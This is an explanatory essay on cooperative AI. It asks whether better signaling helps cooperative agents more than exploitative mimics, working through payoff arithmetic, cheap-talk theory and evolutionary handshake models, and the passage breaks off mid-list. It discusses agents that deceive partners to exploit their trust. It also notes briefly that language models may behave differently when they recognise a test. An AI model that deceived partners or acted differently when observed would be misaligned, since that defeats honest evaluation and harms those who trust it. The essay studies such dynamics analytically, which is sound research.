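# Does better signaling help cooperative AI agents more than exploitative ones?

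## The two views of signaling, and how to compare them

Cooperative AI is a research field that looks for ways to help people, organizations and machines improve their joint welfare. Much of it concerns AI agents, programs that buy, negotiate, schedule or write code on someone's behalf with little supervision. Most agents that work together today have the same owner. *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a June 2026 funding call from a research charity, the Cooperative AI Foundation, and several partners, describes how agents with different owners are beginning to meet on shared digital infrastructure. Because those owners want different things, an agent that meets a stranger's agent has to decide how far to trust it, and often its only evidence is what the other agent chooses to send.

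A signal is a message, mark or act that an agent sends because of its effect on what others do. Examples include a promise to deliver on time, a security certificate and an advance payment. Signaling ability is skill both at sending signals that others believe and at judging the signals that others send.

Researchers want to advance skills that help cooperative agents more than exploitative ones, but they disagree about whether signaling is one of those skills. Cooperative agents need some way to find and convince each other. But if a signal wins trust, exploitative agents have the most to gain from copying it, even though the signal should keep them out.

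### Two games and some definitions

Two small games make the incentives explicit. In each, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 each | 5 each |
| A player cooperates alone | 0 | 0 |
| A player defects alone | 5 | 3 |
| Both defect | 1 each | 1 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player gets more by defecting whatever the other player does: 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. But if both defect, each gets 1, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. The stag hunt is named after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. In this game, the best reply to cooperation is to cooperate and the best reply to defection is to defect, so a player's choice depends on how confident they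 are that their partner will cooperate. If p is the chance that the partner hunts the stag, a player should hunt it too when 5p is greater than 3p + (1 − p), which is when p is above one third.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), which laid out the field's agenda, uses both games with other payoffs, and the difference matters for signaling. In its stag hunt, a hare hunter receives 0 whatever the partner does, and so has no reason to mislead. With the payoffs in the table, a lone hare hunter gets 3 and two hare hunters get 1 each, so a player who has settled on hare still prefers a partner who hunts stag. That player has a motive to lie, even though both players do best by cooperating. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, Dafoe and colleagues say, talk cannot help two players who know the payoffs, since each does better by defecting regardless of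 what the other says or intends. A conditional commitment, which binds a player to cooperate if and only if the other does, would help.

As a working definition, a cooperator is an agent that will cooperate with a partner it expects to cooperate. The Cooperative AI Foundation's course text *4 Cooperative Agents* describes a formal definition as tricky and still a matter of research. In a single prisoner's dilemma, an agent will cooperate only if something outside the payoff table leads it to, such as a commitment to cooperate with partners it expects to cooperate, or some regard for the partner. An exploiter is an agent that gains by winning trust and then defecting. Cooperators and exploiters both want others to trust them, so exploiters engage in mimicry, which means sending the signal that cooperators use.

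A capability has asymmetric benefit if it helps cooperators more than exploiters when it spreads. The comparison has to assume that everyone has the capability, because nearly any skill helps cooperators if only they have it.

Results from these games do not transfer directly to AI systems in use. Cecilia Elena Tilli argued in *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* (2025) that prisoner's dilemma experiments with current language models give no robust evidence of how advanced agents will behave. The games are far simpler than real interactions, they probably appear in the models' training data, and a model may behave differently if it recognizes a test. The games are still good enough for working out who gains from a lie.

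### The case for and the case against

Dafoe and colleagues treat communication as one of four groups of cooperative capability, along with understanding other agents, making commitments and building institutions. Its difficulty depends on how far the agents' interests agree. Agents mainly need a common vocabulary when their interests coincide. If their interests are wholly opposed, they have no reason to communicate, since any message one wants to get across is one the other would rather not receive. Dafoe and colleagues think pure conflict is rare. The problems of trust and deception arise in mixed-motive settings, where interests partly agree and partly clash.

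Near the end of the paper, Dafoe and colleagues ask which capabilities serve cooperation more than coercion. Their first example is cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send, non-binding and impossible to check. They call skill at it "plausibly cooperation-biased", because an agent can ignore a cheap-talk channel that does not benefit it. If that is right, better cheap talk cannot leave agents worse off than silence would, and a channel that stays in use must benefit its listeners. The argument is only one sentence long, and it relies on listeners noticing when a channel stops benefiting them, which a competent liar will try to prevent. Dafoe and colleagues also name other advances that may favor honesty, including trusted mediators and hardware that can verify observations.

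The case against comes from the same paper. To cooperate through communication when motives are mixed, an agent has to learn to send messages that others take as honest, and to tell honest messages from deceptive ones. Dafoe and colleagues observe that coercive communication benefits from the same abilities. By coercion they mean getting something through threats or force, whereas an exploiter relies on misplaced trust, but an exploiter benefits at least as much from seeming honest as an extortionist does. Both passages can be true, since training in communication may produce better liars even if listeners are free to stop listening.

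Dafoe and colleagues also give a reason to be hopeful about skills that can both help and harm others. Their "Hypothesis that Broad Cooperative Competence is Beneficial" holds that large, widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to raise welfare on balance. They argue that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, much as two chess players who train equally hard gain no advantage over each other, while gains in cooperative skill add up. As evidence, they note that cells joined into organisms and tribes into cities and states, and that these larger cooperative structures seem to have done better than smaller parasitic ones.

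For signaling, this would mean that better lying and better lie detection offset each other. That happens only if both improve at a similar rate among the agents that actually meet. Dafoe and colleagues say the argument works best for coercion that only transfers wealth, and the prisoner's dilemma shows why that qualification is needed. A single betrayal mostly transfers wealth, since the pair earns 5 in total instead of 6. But if lying improves so much faster than detection that cooperators stop trusting anyone, each pair of them earns 2. Most of the damage from mimicry would then be lost cooperation, which no gain to an exploiter offsets.

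### Favoring some skills over others

In the Cooperative AI Foundation's March 2022 seminar *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI*, Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin argued that skills which make an agent strong among other agents can lower social welfare. For example, understanding others makes it easier to deceive them, and an agent that can commit to a peaceful agreement can also commit to a threat. They concluded that, when funding research, the foundation should favor skills that robustly raise social welfare over skills that are "dangerously dual-use", meaning they serve harmful ends as readily as good ones. They called this differential progress on cooperative intelligence, and added that nobody can know whether they are making it without a rigorous way to define and measure it. Signaling uses both of the skills in their examples, because an agent needs some understanding of its listener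 to choose a message the listener will believe, and many important messages are promises.

The Cooperative AI Foundation has adopted the principle. It says it wants to advance capabilities that raise social welfare in a wide range of environments more than capabilities that also serve deception, manipulation or the disempowering of other agents. It has not decided which kind signaling is. Tilli's list of agent properties, from November 2025, puts credible communication in the same group as persuasiveness, coerciveness and deception, and lists skill at judging who is trustworthy under another heading. Tilli makes no claim about which of these are desirable, since that depends on an agent's other properties and on where it is deployed. Tilli also separates capabilities, meaning what an agent can do, from propensities, meaning what it tends to do. Signaling ability is a capability, and cooperators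 differ from exploiters mostly in their propensities, so either can have it.

The foundation takes a more cautious view in its teaching material. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *7 Back-fire Risks* is part of the curriculum for an online course that ran in July and August 2026, according to staff member NataliaFA (2026). In it, the foundation says that essentially all capabilities that give influence over others, including over what they understand about the world, are dual-use. By that standard, signaling ability is dual-use by definition, because a signal exists to change what others do. The foundation says it is not yet clear what differential progress would mean in practice. It advises researchers to err on the side of caution and to consult safety-minded colleagues before taking up risky directions. It also offers grants for work on whether particular capabilities help or harm cooperation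 overall, a high-priority area described in its *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*.

Another argument is that restraint would achieve little. In the introductory post *Cooperative AI*, a member of the foundation's staff accepts that cooperation requires the same capabilities as deception, manipulation and extortion, but points out that others are developing them anyway, which leaves the field to study them and steer their development. One reader guessed in reply that the AI best optimized for building trust probably cannot also be the best liar, which would support the optimists if true. The reader argued by analogy with role-playing games, in which a character has a fixed number of points to divide among its traits, but a language model may not have such a limit.

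### When a signal creates trust

A little arithmetic, offered as an illustration, helps to locate the disagreement. Suppose that a share q of all agents are cooperators and the rest are exploiters. A cooperator sends the signal with probability h. An exploiter sends it with probability m, the mimicry rate. A listener who trusts a cooperator gains b, a listener who trusts an exploiter loses l, and a listener who refuses gets 0. Of all encounters, a share q·h brings a signaling cooperator and a share (1 − q)·m brings a signaling exploiter. Trusting whoever signals therefore pays when

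q·h·b > (1 − q)·m·l

The prisoner's dilemma gives values for b and l. If refusing means both players defect and get 1, then trusting a cooperator gains 3 − 1 = 2 and trusting an exploiter loses 1 − 0 = 1. The stag hunt gives the same values. Hunting the stag instead of the hare gains 5 − 3 = 2 if the partner also hunts the stag, and loses 1 − 0 = 1 if the partner does not.

Now suppose a quarter of the agents are cooperators and all of them signal, so q = 0.25 and h = 1. Without a signal, trusting everyone gains an average of 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 per encounter and loses 0.75 × 1 = 0.75, so a sensible listener trusts nobody. If there is a signal and no exploiter copies it, trusting only the agents that signal still gains 0.5 and loses nothing. If a share m of exploiters copy it, the loss is 0.75 × m, which equals the gain when m = 2/3. The signal therefore creates trust as long as m is below 2/3.

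That is a weaker condition than asymmetric benefit. In the prisoner's dilemma, an exploiter that wins a cooperator's trust gets 5 instead of 1, a gain of 4. With these numbers, it meets a cooperator one time in four, so the average exploiter gains 4 × 0.25 × m = m. The table compares this with the average gain of a cooperator that trusts every signaler.

| Mimicry rate m | Share of signalers who are cooperators | Average gain, cooperator | Average gain, exploiter |
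|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2/7 | 54% | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 2/3 | 33% | 0 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 25% | −0.25 | 1.00 |

Between 2/7 and 2/3, cooperators still do better with the signal than without it, but exploiters gain more from it than cooperators do. Above 2/3, cooperators do better if they ignore the signal, and the gains in the bottom row last only until they start ignoring it.

Dividing both sides by h shows that trust is worthwhile as long as m/h stays below q·b / ((1 − q)·l). This limit doesn't depend on skill at signaling, and it can vary widely. If cooperators make up 5% of the population instead of 25%, the signal stops working once about one exploiter in ten copies it. If a betrayed listener loses 10 instead of 1, as might happen to an agent that hands over access to a bank account, the limit drops from 2/3 to 1/15. If more than a third of agents are cooperators, trusting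 everyone is already worthwhile at the original stakes, and the signal is useful only for showing whom to refuse.

The test assumes that listeners know the shares and that the shares stay fixed. But m is unlikely to stay low by itself, because an exploiter that mimics gains 1 per encounter on average while trust lasts, and one that does not mimic gains nothing. The test also assumes that agents need signals. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) raises the possibility that sufficiently similar agents can predict each other's behavior and need little explicit communication. This might apply to near-copies of one model, but is less likely to apply to agents built by different companies.

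The dispute then depends on how h and m change as signaling ability improves. Better sending raises h when cooperators have it and m when exploiters do, but h cannot exceed 1. Where cooperators lack a shared vocabulary or a way to reach each other, h is low and a general improvement in sending can help them. Where nearly every cooperator already gets its signal across, further improvement can raise only m. Better judging helps listeners detect exploiters' copies of the signal. A listener who catches half of the copies faces the same odds as if m were half as large, and with the numbers above could keep trusting the remaining signalers even if every exploiter mimicked. But if the listener also rejects half of the honest signalers, m/h is effectively unchanged.

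## Cheap-talk theory: when free messages can be believed

Cheap talk gives the listener nothing to check, so it is the hardest case for the view that signaling favors cooperators. Economists have worked out when a listener should believe it anyway. This depends mostly on what the speaker wants the listener to believe, and very little on how well the speaker talks.

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996), a survey of the subject, starts with a job applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low. The employer considers both equally likely, and wants to give her a demanding job if her ability is high and an undemanding one if it is low. If Sally wants the job that suits her, a lie would only get her the wrong job, so the employer can believe her. But if the demanding job pays so well that she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability either way, and the claim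 carries no information. With Farrell and Rabin's payoffs, the employer then does best to give every applicant the undemanding job, and a high-ability Sally gets a payoff of 0 instead of 2.

An agent that claims to be a cooperator is like the Sally who wants the demanding job regardless of her ability. Exploiters lose nothing by copying a free signal, so all of them copy it as long as any listener trusts it. In the earlier example, where a quarter of the agents are cooperators, this raises the mimicry rate well above the limit of 2/3, so listeners do better by ignoring the claim.

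Farrell and Rabin point out that every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, in which speakers send messages unrelated to the truth and listeners ignore them. This is an equilibrium because neither side would gain by changing its behavior alone. Truthful messages would still be ignored, and listeners would learn nothing by paying attention. Farrell and Rabin find babbling an absurd prediction when the speaker has no reason to lie. They argue that people who share a language start from the usual meaning of a sentence, then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

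### When interests partly agree

Most speakers fall between the two Sallys. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes a speaker whose wishes differ from the listener's by a limited amount. It shows that in equilibrium the speaker in effect divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reports only which interval contains the truth. *Cheap Talk* (Dean, 2017), a set of lecture slides, works through a simple case in which the listener has the upward bias. Giving that bias to the speaker instead produces the mirror image.

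Suppose a contractor knows how large a budget a project needs, and the client does not. The need, t, can be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The client wants to set a budget of exactly t. The contractor wants t + β, where β is its bias, and the client knows β. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual budget and the one it wants.

Exact figures cannot work here. If the client believed them, the contractor would add β to the truth. If the client subtracted β to correct for that, the contractor would add 2β. But the two can still use a pair of vague messages, "small" for needs below some boundary x and "large" for needs above it:

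1. A client who hears "small" knows only that t is between 0 and x, and sets the budget at the midpoint, x/2. A client who hears "large" sets it at (1 + x)/2.
2. A contractor whose need is exactly x must be indifferent between the messages. The budget it wants, x + β, must therefore lie halfway between the two on offer, so x + β = x/2 + 1/4.
3. Solving for x gives x = 1/2 − 2β.

At β = 0.1 the boundary is 0.3, and the two budgets are 0.15 and 0.65. A contractor that needs 0.2 would like 0.3, but it can only get 0.15 by telling the truth or 0.65 by lying. It tells the truth because the only exaggeration available would give it a budget further from 0.3.

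Without information, the client would set the budget at 0.5 and expect a loss of 1/12, or 0.083. With the two messages, the expected loss falls to (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or 0.031. Three messages are impossible at this bias because each interval must be 4β longer than the one below it, and three intervals would not fit between 0 and 1.

| Bias β | Most messages that can carry meaning | Boundaries | Client's expected loss |
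|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.031 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (babbling) | none | 0.083 |

The contractor also gains. Its expected loss is always the client's plus β², so both losses fall by the same amount. At β = 0.1, the contractor's falls from 0.093 to 0.041. On average, the contractor gets no more money than the project needs, because the client knows what each message means and sets the budget accordingly. The contractor's wish to exaggerate only makes its messages less precise. Being more eloquent would not help it, but its messages could be more informative if its interests were closer to the client's.

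### Promises and plans

Cooperators also need to talk about what they will do, and a speaker's plans can change with the listener's reply. Farrell and Rabin give two tests for such messages. A message is self-committing if the speaker wants to carry it out once the listener believes it. It is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. If two colleagues want to eat together and one says where she will eat, her message passes both tests. The table applies the tests to the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, with the payoffs from the earlier section.

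| Message | Self-committing? | Self-signaling? |
|---|---|---|
| "I will cooperate" (prisoner's dilemma) | No. If the listener cooperates, the speaker gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. | No. A speaker who plans to defect gets 5 if the listener cooperates and 1 if not. |
| "I will hunt stag" (stag hunt) | Yes. If the listener hunts stag, the speaker gets 5 from stag and 3 from hare. | No. A speaker who plans to hunt hare gets 3 if the listener hunts stag and 1 if not. |

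In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate would fail even if the listener believed it, because the listener would still do better by defecting. Farrell and Rabin add that people in experiments with moderate stakes often behave as if they wanted to cooperate whenever the other player does. Such players fit the definition of a cooperator, and talk can help two of them because each may hold back only because they are unsure what the other expects. But an exploiter makes the same promise and gains 4 if it works. Talk can therefore help two cooperators settle their plans if they already have some reason to trust each other, but neither can learn from it whether the partner is a cooperator.

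Whether talk helps in the stag hunt is more disputed. Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that "I will hunt stag" conveys nothing in such a game, because a player who will hunt hare still wants the other to hunt stag. In the version that Farrell and Rabin discuss, a hare hunter gets 8 if the other player hunts stag and 7 if not, so both kinds of player have a reason to send the message, and hearing it doesn't help tell them apart. Farrell and Rabin accept the force of the argument, but suspect that talk would still do a good deal to get both players to hunt stag.

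Their suspicion is reasonable when the speaker has not yet decided. A speaker who expects to be believed will want to hunt stag too, because the payoff is 5 instead of 3. The lie helps only a speaker who is already set on hare, and that speaker gives up 2 by not hunting stag with a willing partner, whereas a liar in the prisoner's dilemma gives up nothing. Aumann's objection applies fully to agents with a fixed habit of defecting, and much less to agents that choose the action with the highest payoff after sending their message.

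Whether a message changes what the listener does also depends on the listener's payoffs. With the payoffs used here, hunting stag is the listener's better choice only if the chance that the partner hunts stag is above one third. With Farrell and Rabin's payoffs, where two stag hunters get 9 each and two hare hunters get 7 each, that chance has to be above seven eighths. A message that shifts beliefs only a little may therefore be enough to make the listener hunt stag with the first payoffs but not with the second.

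The difficulty disappears if a defector gains nothing from others' cooperation. Dean describes villagers who can hunt successfully only if all of them take part. A successful hunt is worth 1 to each, and hunting has a private cost that may be slightly more than 1. With two villagers and every cost from 0 to 1.25 equally likely, neither hunts without talk. Each would hunt only if the chance that the other hunts were higher than his own cost. If both planned to hunt whenever their cost was below some cutoff, that chance would be smaller than the cutoff, so a villager with a cost just below it would stay at home. This is true of any cutoff above zero. If both first call out "yes" or "no", everyone with a cost below 1 can say yes and hunt if the other also says yes. Both then hunt 64% of the time. Nobody has a reason to call out a false "yes", because a villager who stays at home gets nothing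 from the other's effort.

### How little common interest is enough

Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013), in *Communication and Common Interest*, used a large sample of games to test whether free messages stop carrying information as soon as interests diverge seriously, as these examples could suggest. In each game the world is in one of three equally likely states. A speaker sees the state and sends one of three signals, and a listener picks one of three acts. They drew the payoffs at random and scored each game by how similarly the two players ranked the acts, from 0 (opposite rankings in every state) to 1 (identical rankings in every state). They then searched 1,500 games at each level by computer for equilibria in which the speaker's signals carry information and the listener uses it.

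The share of games with such an equilibrium rose steadily with common interest. To their surprise, it was not quite zero at the bottom. They built a simplified example, in which the speaker's payoff comes first in each pair:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 5, 5 | 2, 4 | 2, 1 |
| Act 2 | 6, 0 | 0, 6 | 3, 0 |
| Act 3 | 0, 6 | 6, 0 | 0, 3 |

The speaker sends one signal in state 1, another in state 3, and either of them with equal chance in state 2. A listener who gets the state 1 signal is tempted by act 3, which has a payoff of 6 in state 1. But one time in three the true state is 2, where act 3 has a payoff of 0. Act 3 is worth 4 on average and act 1 is worth 4.67, so the listener chooses act 1, which the speaker likes almost as much as its favorite. The signal's ambiguity keeps the listener from taking advantage of it. At this equilibrium, the listener's acts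 carry 0.67 bits of information about the state, out of a possible 1.58.

The signals carry information between players with opposite rankings, but neither player benefits. A listener who ignored the signals and always chose act 1 would average 3.33, the same as it gets by listening, and the speaker would average 3 either way. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez note that this makes the equilibrium fragile, because the listener can stop paying attention without losing anything. Some of their other cases at zero common interest were less fragile. They make no claim about games in which one player's gain is always the other's loss.

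An equilibrium may also exist without any population ever reaching it. Martínez and Godfrey-Smith (2015), in *Common Interest and Signaling Games*, simulated populations in which strategies that earn more become more common, with 1,000 random starting points for each game. Communication evolved in very few runs at zero common interest and in most runs at full common interest. Since the payoffs are random, these shares don't measure how often real agents face such incentives. But the results do support, in a very different family of games, Crawford and Sobel's conclusion that free messages can carry more information when interests are closer.

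### The option to ignore

The optimists argued that an agent can ignore a channel that does not benefit it. This is true for a listener who knows the mimicry rate m. If a quarter of the agents are cooperators and all cooperators signal, trusting agents who signal yields 0.5 − 0.75m per encounter. The listener trusts them when this value is positive and ignores them otherwise, so it never does worse than it would without signals.

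Listeners can protect themselves from loss by ignoring signals that aren't worth trusting, but this doesn't ensure that signaling helps cooperators more than exploiters. Exploiters can gain more than cooperators from a signal that is still worth trusting. Once it is no longer worth trusting and listeners ignore it, honest senders lose the partners they would have found through it.

A listener that misjudges m does not have this protection. If it believes that 30% of exploiters copy the signal when 90% do, it expects to gain 0.275 per encounter but loses 0.175. Experience may not correct the mistake quickly. Even when m is 30% and trust is worthwhile, 47% of the agents it trusts betray it, compared with 73% when m is 90%. Over ten encounters with trusted agents, that means about five betrayals rather than seven, and the listener has to notice each one. Overestimating m can last even longer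 as a mistake, because a listener that has stopped trusting the signal no longer finds out what trusting it would have led to.

Equilibrium theory assumes that each player correctly anticipates how the others behave, so it leaves out mistaken predictions and differences in signaling ability. In the lecture slides *Deceived while Rational*, Crawford (2019) points out that in equilibrium a listener ignores an enemy's free message because it carries no information, yet deception between enemies is common and often works. Crawford (2003) had offered an explanation in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, using the example of the Allies' feint at Calais before the Normandy landings. In that model, some players reason everything through, while others follow a rule of thumb, such as believing what they hear or assuming the opposite. When careful players are common among both speakers and listeners, messages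 don't change the outcome. If careful players are rare, those who speak send whatever misleads the most common type of naive listener. Naive listeners could ignore the message, but they don't because they think they already know how to interpret it.

The same idea applies to the contractor and the client. Suppose the contractor names an exact figure and each side tries to outguess the other. The table compares the resulting budget with what the project needs, leaving out the ends of the scale.

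| | Contractor adds β | Contractor adds 2β |
|---|---|---|
| Client subtracts nothing | β too high | 2β too high |
| Client subtracts β | correct | β too high |
| Client subtracts 2β | β too low | correct |

If the contractor is one step ahead, it gets exactly the budget it wants. If both sides then improve by one step, the budget stays the same. Dafoe and colleagues expect this kind of offsetting when everyone's skills grow together. If only the client improves by one step, the budget is correct, but if the client becomes warier than that, it sets the budget too low and both lose. The damage also depends on how far apart their interests are. At β = 0.1, a client who falls for one step of exaggeration loses 0.01, far less than the 0.083 it would lose by ignoring the contractor. Being fooled is worse than ignoring the contractor only when β is above about 0.29.

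People seem to be too trusting. Crawford describes an experiment by Wang, Spezio and Camerer in which a speaker saw a number from 1 to 5 and sent a message about it, and a listener then chose an action from 1 to 5. When the speaker wanted an action 2 higher than the listener did, the only equilibrium was babbling, and the listener should have chosen 3 whatever the message. The speakers exaggerated, but their messages still followed the truth to some extent, and the listeners believed them more than they should have. Less information got through as interests moved apart, as Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts.

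Even a perfectly informed listener protects only itself. Farrell and Rabin discuss two competing firms, one of which proposes that both cut output and keep it low as long as neither cheats. Suppose the firms have no production costs and the price is 12 minus the total quantity they sell. Each sells 4 units and earns 16 if they compete, but earns 18 if both cut to 3 units. The proposal is self-committing if the firms care enough about future profits. It is not self-signaling, because a firm that persuades its rival to cut output can sell 4.5 units and earn 20.25 until the rival reacts.

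Farrell and Rabin note that antitrust law discourages such talk between firms and that experiments generally support the law, although by Aumann's reasoning the talk should be harmless. If it works, the two firms together gain 4, while their customers lose 14 through higher prices and smaller purchases. Both firms have good reason to keep listening to each other, and the customers cannot protect themselves by ignoring the talk because they are not part of it.

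## Evolutionary models: how cooperators find each other and how they are copied

Equilibrium theory identifies free messages that listeners could keep believing, but it does not explain how a population would come to believe them. Evolutionary models address that question with much simpler agents. Each agent follows a fixed rule, such as "always defect", and usually meets others at random. Rules that earn more become more common, either because the agents that follow them leave more offspring or because other agents imitate them. Occasionally a mutation (a random change) introduces a new rule. Exploiters in these models follow rules that earn well, without planning to deceive anyone.

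### The secret handshake

Arthur Robson showed in *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990) how a few cooperators could establish themselves among defectors. They need a signal that nobody else is sending. In this strategy, called the secret handshake, each of them sends the signal, cooperates with partners who also send it, and defects against everyone else.

With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used so far, defectors earn 1 from each other. They also earn 1 from handshakers, because a handshaker defects when it sees no signal. If handshakers are a share x of the population, each earns 3 when it meets another handshaker and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 2x. This is more than the defectors' 1 for any x above 0, so handshakers spread.

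Mimics do better as handshakers become more common. A mimic sends the signal and then defects against everyone, so it gets 5 from each handshaker and 1 from anyone else, an average of 1 + 4x. If mimics make up a share y of the population, they lower the handshakers' average to 1 + 2x − y, because a handshaker gets 0 from a mimic. The table shows the payoffs for four illustrative population mixes.

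| Stage | Handshakers | Mimics | Silent defectors | A handshaker earns | A mimic earns | A silent defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The signal is new | 5% | 0% | 95% | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1 |
| Cooperation is common | 90% | 1% | 9% | 2.79 | 4.60 | 1 |
| Copying is common | 30% | 65% | 5% | 0.95 | 2.20 | 1 |
| Few handshakers remain | 1% | 94% | 5% | 0.08 | 1.04 | 1 |

Mimics earn more than handshakers at every stage. Once y is above 2x, handshakers earn less than even the silent defectors. This is the same limit on the mimicry rate as in the earlier arithmetic, and nothing in the game keeps mimics below it. Robson concluded that in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, the handshake can produce cooperation only temporarily.

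The mimics have no defense against a second group of handshakers with a different signal, so the cycle can start again. Wiseman and Yilankaya (1999), in *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, studied this cycle for a signal that lowers the sender's payoff. As mutations become extremely rare, the population cooperates half the time on average. In simulations with more frequent mutations, cooperation could last for long periods. The level of cooperation was generally highest when mutual cooperation had a much higher payoff than mutual defection and betraying a cooperator added little to that payoff, although in some cases a larger reward for betrayal raised it.

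The cycle is better than permanent defection. Ignoring any payoff lost to sending the signal, the average payoff never falls below its starting level, because even a betrayal gives a pair more in total than mutual defection. But this comparison favors signaling, because the population had no cooperation to lose at the start. The average also doesn't show how the gains are distributed, and the last handshakers in each cycle do far worse than if they had never trusted anyone.

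### When copying does not pay

In the stag hunt, the same handshake has a lasting effect. At first, everyone hunts hare and earns 1. Handshakers then appear, who hunt stag with partners who signal and hare with everyone else. If they make up a share x of the population, they average 1 + 4x. A mimic that signals and then hunts hare gets 3 from each handshaker, for an average of 1 + 2x. It does better than a silent hare hunter but worse than a handshaker, unless mimics outnumber handshakers by more than two to one. Handshakers therefore outcompete the first few mimics, and the population moves to hunting stag. After that, agents no longer need to check for the signal.

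Robson's argument applies to any game with several stable ways of playing that have different payoffs. A handshake can destroy any of these that has a lower payoff than another. Cooperation can be stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma because partners meet again, and the handshake seemed to Robson to make the evolution of cooperation there "ultimately inevitable".

The argument assumes that some signal is unused. Heller and Mohlin (2018), in *Observations on Cooperation*, note that free signals have little effect on the possible outcomes if the population already sends all of them. This obstacle shrinks as the number of signals grows. Suppose hare hunters send n meaningless signals in equal shares, and a group of stag hunters adopts one as its handshake. The group outperforms the hare hunters who share its signal only if it makes up more than 1/(2n + 1) of the population, which is a third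 with one signal, a fifth with two, and about 0.5% with 100. The number of signals therefore matters in models where signals and cooperation evolve together, which Santos, Pacheco and Skyrms (2011) study in *Co-evolution of pre-play signaling and cooperation*.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the same threshold determines when the group will outperform defectors who send other signals. However, defectors who send the group's own signal earn more than the group at any size, and adding more signals does not change this. A larger stock of signals therefore makes it easier to restart cooperation but not to maintain it.

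### Tags that change

Biologists study a similar mechanism in green-beard genes, which make their carriers help each other. The name comes from a thought experiment in which the gene also gives its carriers a green beard, so they can recognize each other. A mimic has the beard but does not help. Known examples of green-beard genes occur in organisms as different as fire ants and yeast, according to *The effect of cheats on siderophore diversity in Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

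In a 2006 model by Jansen and van Baalen, cooperation did best when the mark, or tag, and the helping were not always inherited together. Agents in the model interact with their neighbors on a grid, and separate genes control the tag and the behavior. According to *Evolution of joint cooperation under phenotypic variations*, a tight link between tag and behavior leaves few tags in circulation and little altruism, while a somewhat looser link allows many tags to coexist and altruism to reach high levels. The diversity probably helps because a cheat with one tag can exploit only the agents that trust that tag. If the link is too loose, though, a tag is a poor guide to its bearer's behavior.

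Traulsen and Nowak (2007), in *Chromodynamics of Cooperation in Finite Populations*, turned the contest between new tags and their mimics into a formula. In their model, helping costs the helper c and gives the partner b. Mutations that change only an agent's behavior occur at rate u, and mutations that change both its behavior and its tag occur at rate v. Cooperators outnumber defectors if

b/c > 1 + 2u/v

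A mutation of behavior alone can turn a cooperator into a mimic, a defector that still has the trusted tag. A mutation of both behavior and tag can produce a cooperator with a tag that no defector has yet. If help is worth three times its cost, cooperators are in the majority as long as u is smaller than v. If u is five times v, help must be worth more than eleven times its cost for cooperators to be in the majority. Whether tags favor cooperators depends on the payoffs and on how often mimics arise compared with new tags.

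Cooperators might also slow down copying by hiding their signal. Smaldino, Flamson and McElreath (2018), in *Evolution of Cooperation via Covert Signaling*, modeled signals that similar listeners can understand and others miss, such as a joke that relies on shared knowledge. Open signals reach more people but alienate those who turn out to be different. In the case where agents must work with whoever is at hand, covert signals win if

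(1 − s)/s > β(1 − γ)

Here s is the chance that two agents are similar, β is the extra benefit from a partner who likes the signaler, and γ is how often a similar listener catches a covert signal, compared with an open one. With s = 0.3 and β = 3, covert signals spread even if γ is only 0.25, so secrecy can be favored even when similar listeners miss most covert signals. But Smaldino and colleagues assume that the group has already solved the free-rider problem, so nobody in this model gains by defecting, and the result does not show whether exploiters would learn the covert signals.

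### From signals to records

Agents might instead look at a few of a partner's past actions toward others, as in Heller and Mohlin's 2018 model. A small share of agents in the model have fixed habits, so a partner that has often defected is more likely to defect again.

Whether this supports cooperation depends on which partners an agent gains most by betraying. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, defecting adds 2 to an agent's payoff against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector. In games of this kind, under mild conditions, the only stable outcome is that everybody defects, because an agent gives up less by cooperating when its partner is likely to defect. Agents that cooperate at all would therefore be most willing to cooperate with partners that have bad records, and an agent that always defected would be treated better than the rest.

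If defecting against a cooperator yields 4 instead of 5, and cooperating with a defector yields −1 instead of 0, then defecting adds 1 against a cooperator and 2 against a defector. Cooperation can then be stable if agents see at least two of a partner's past actions. They cooperate with partners whose visible record shows no defections, defect against those with two or more, and sometimes defect against those with one.

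Heller and Mohlin then add a secret handshake that costs a little to send and a little to check. With the original payoffs, the population has no stable state and moves back and forth between cooperation and defection. With the altered payoffs, it moves to lasting cooperation in three steps:

1. Handshakers invade the defectors.
2. Agents that send the signal but look at records, instead of paying to check their partners' signals, replace the handshakers.
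3. Agents that look at records and no longer send the signal replace those that do.

The signal helps cooperators only during the transition. By the time exploiters might copy it, the agents they meet no longer rely on it.

Better records could also restore cooperation in the original game. If agents see only how a partner treated those who cooperated with it, cooperation can be stable in every prisoner's dilemma, because an agent can defect against a defector without damaging its own record. The effect of a record therefore depends on which past actions it contains, as well as how many.

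### The price of deception

In the handshake models, a mimic needs no skill. Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, let the ability to deceive evolve along with agents' preferences. They make four main assumptions:

1. Each agent has preferences, which may differ from its actual payoffs, and a level of sophistication. The lowest level is free, and each higher level costs more.
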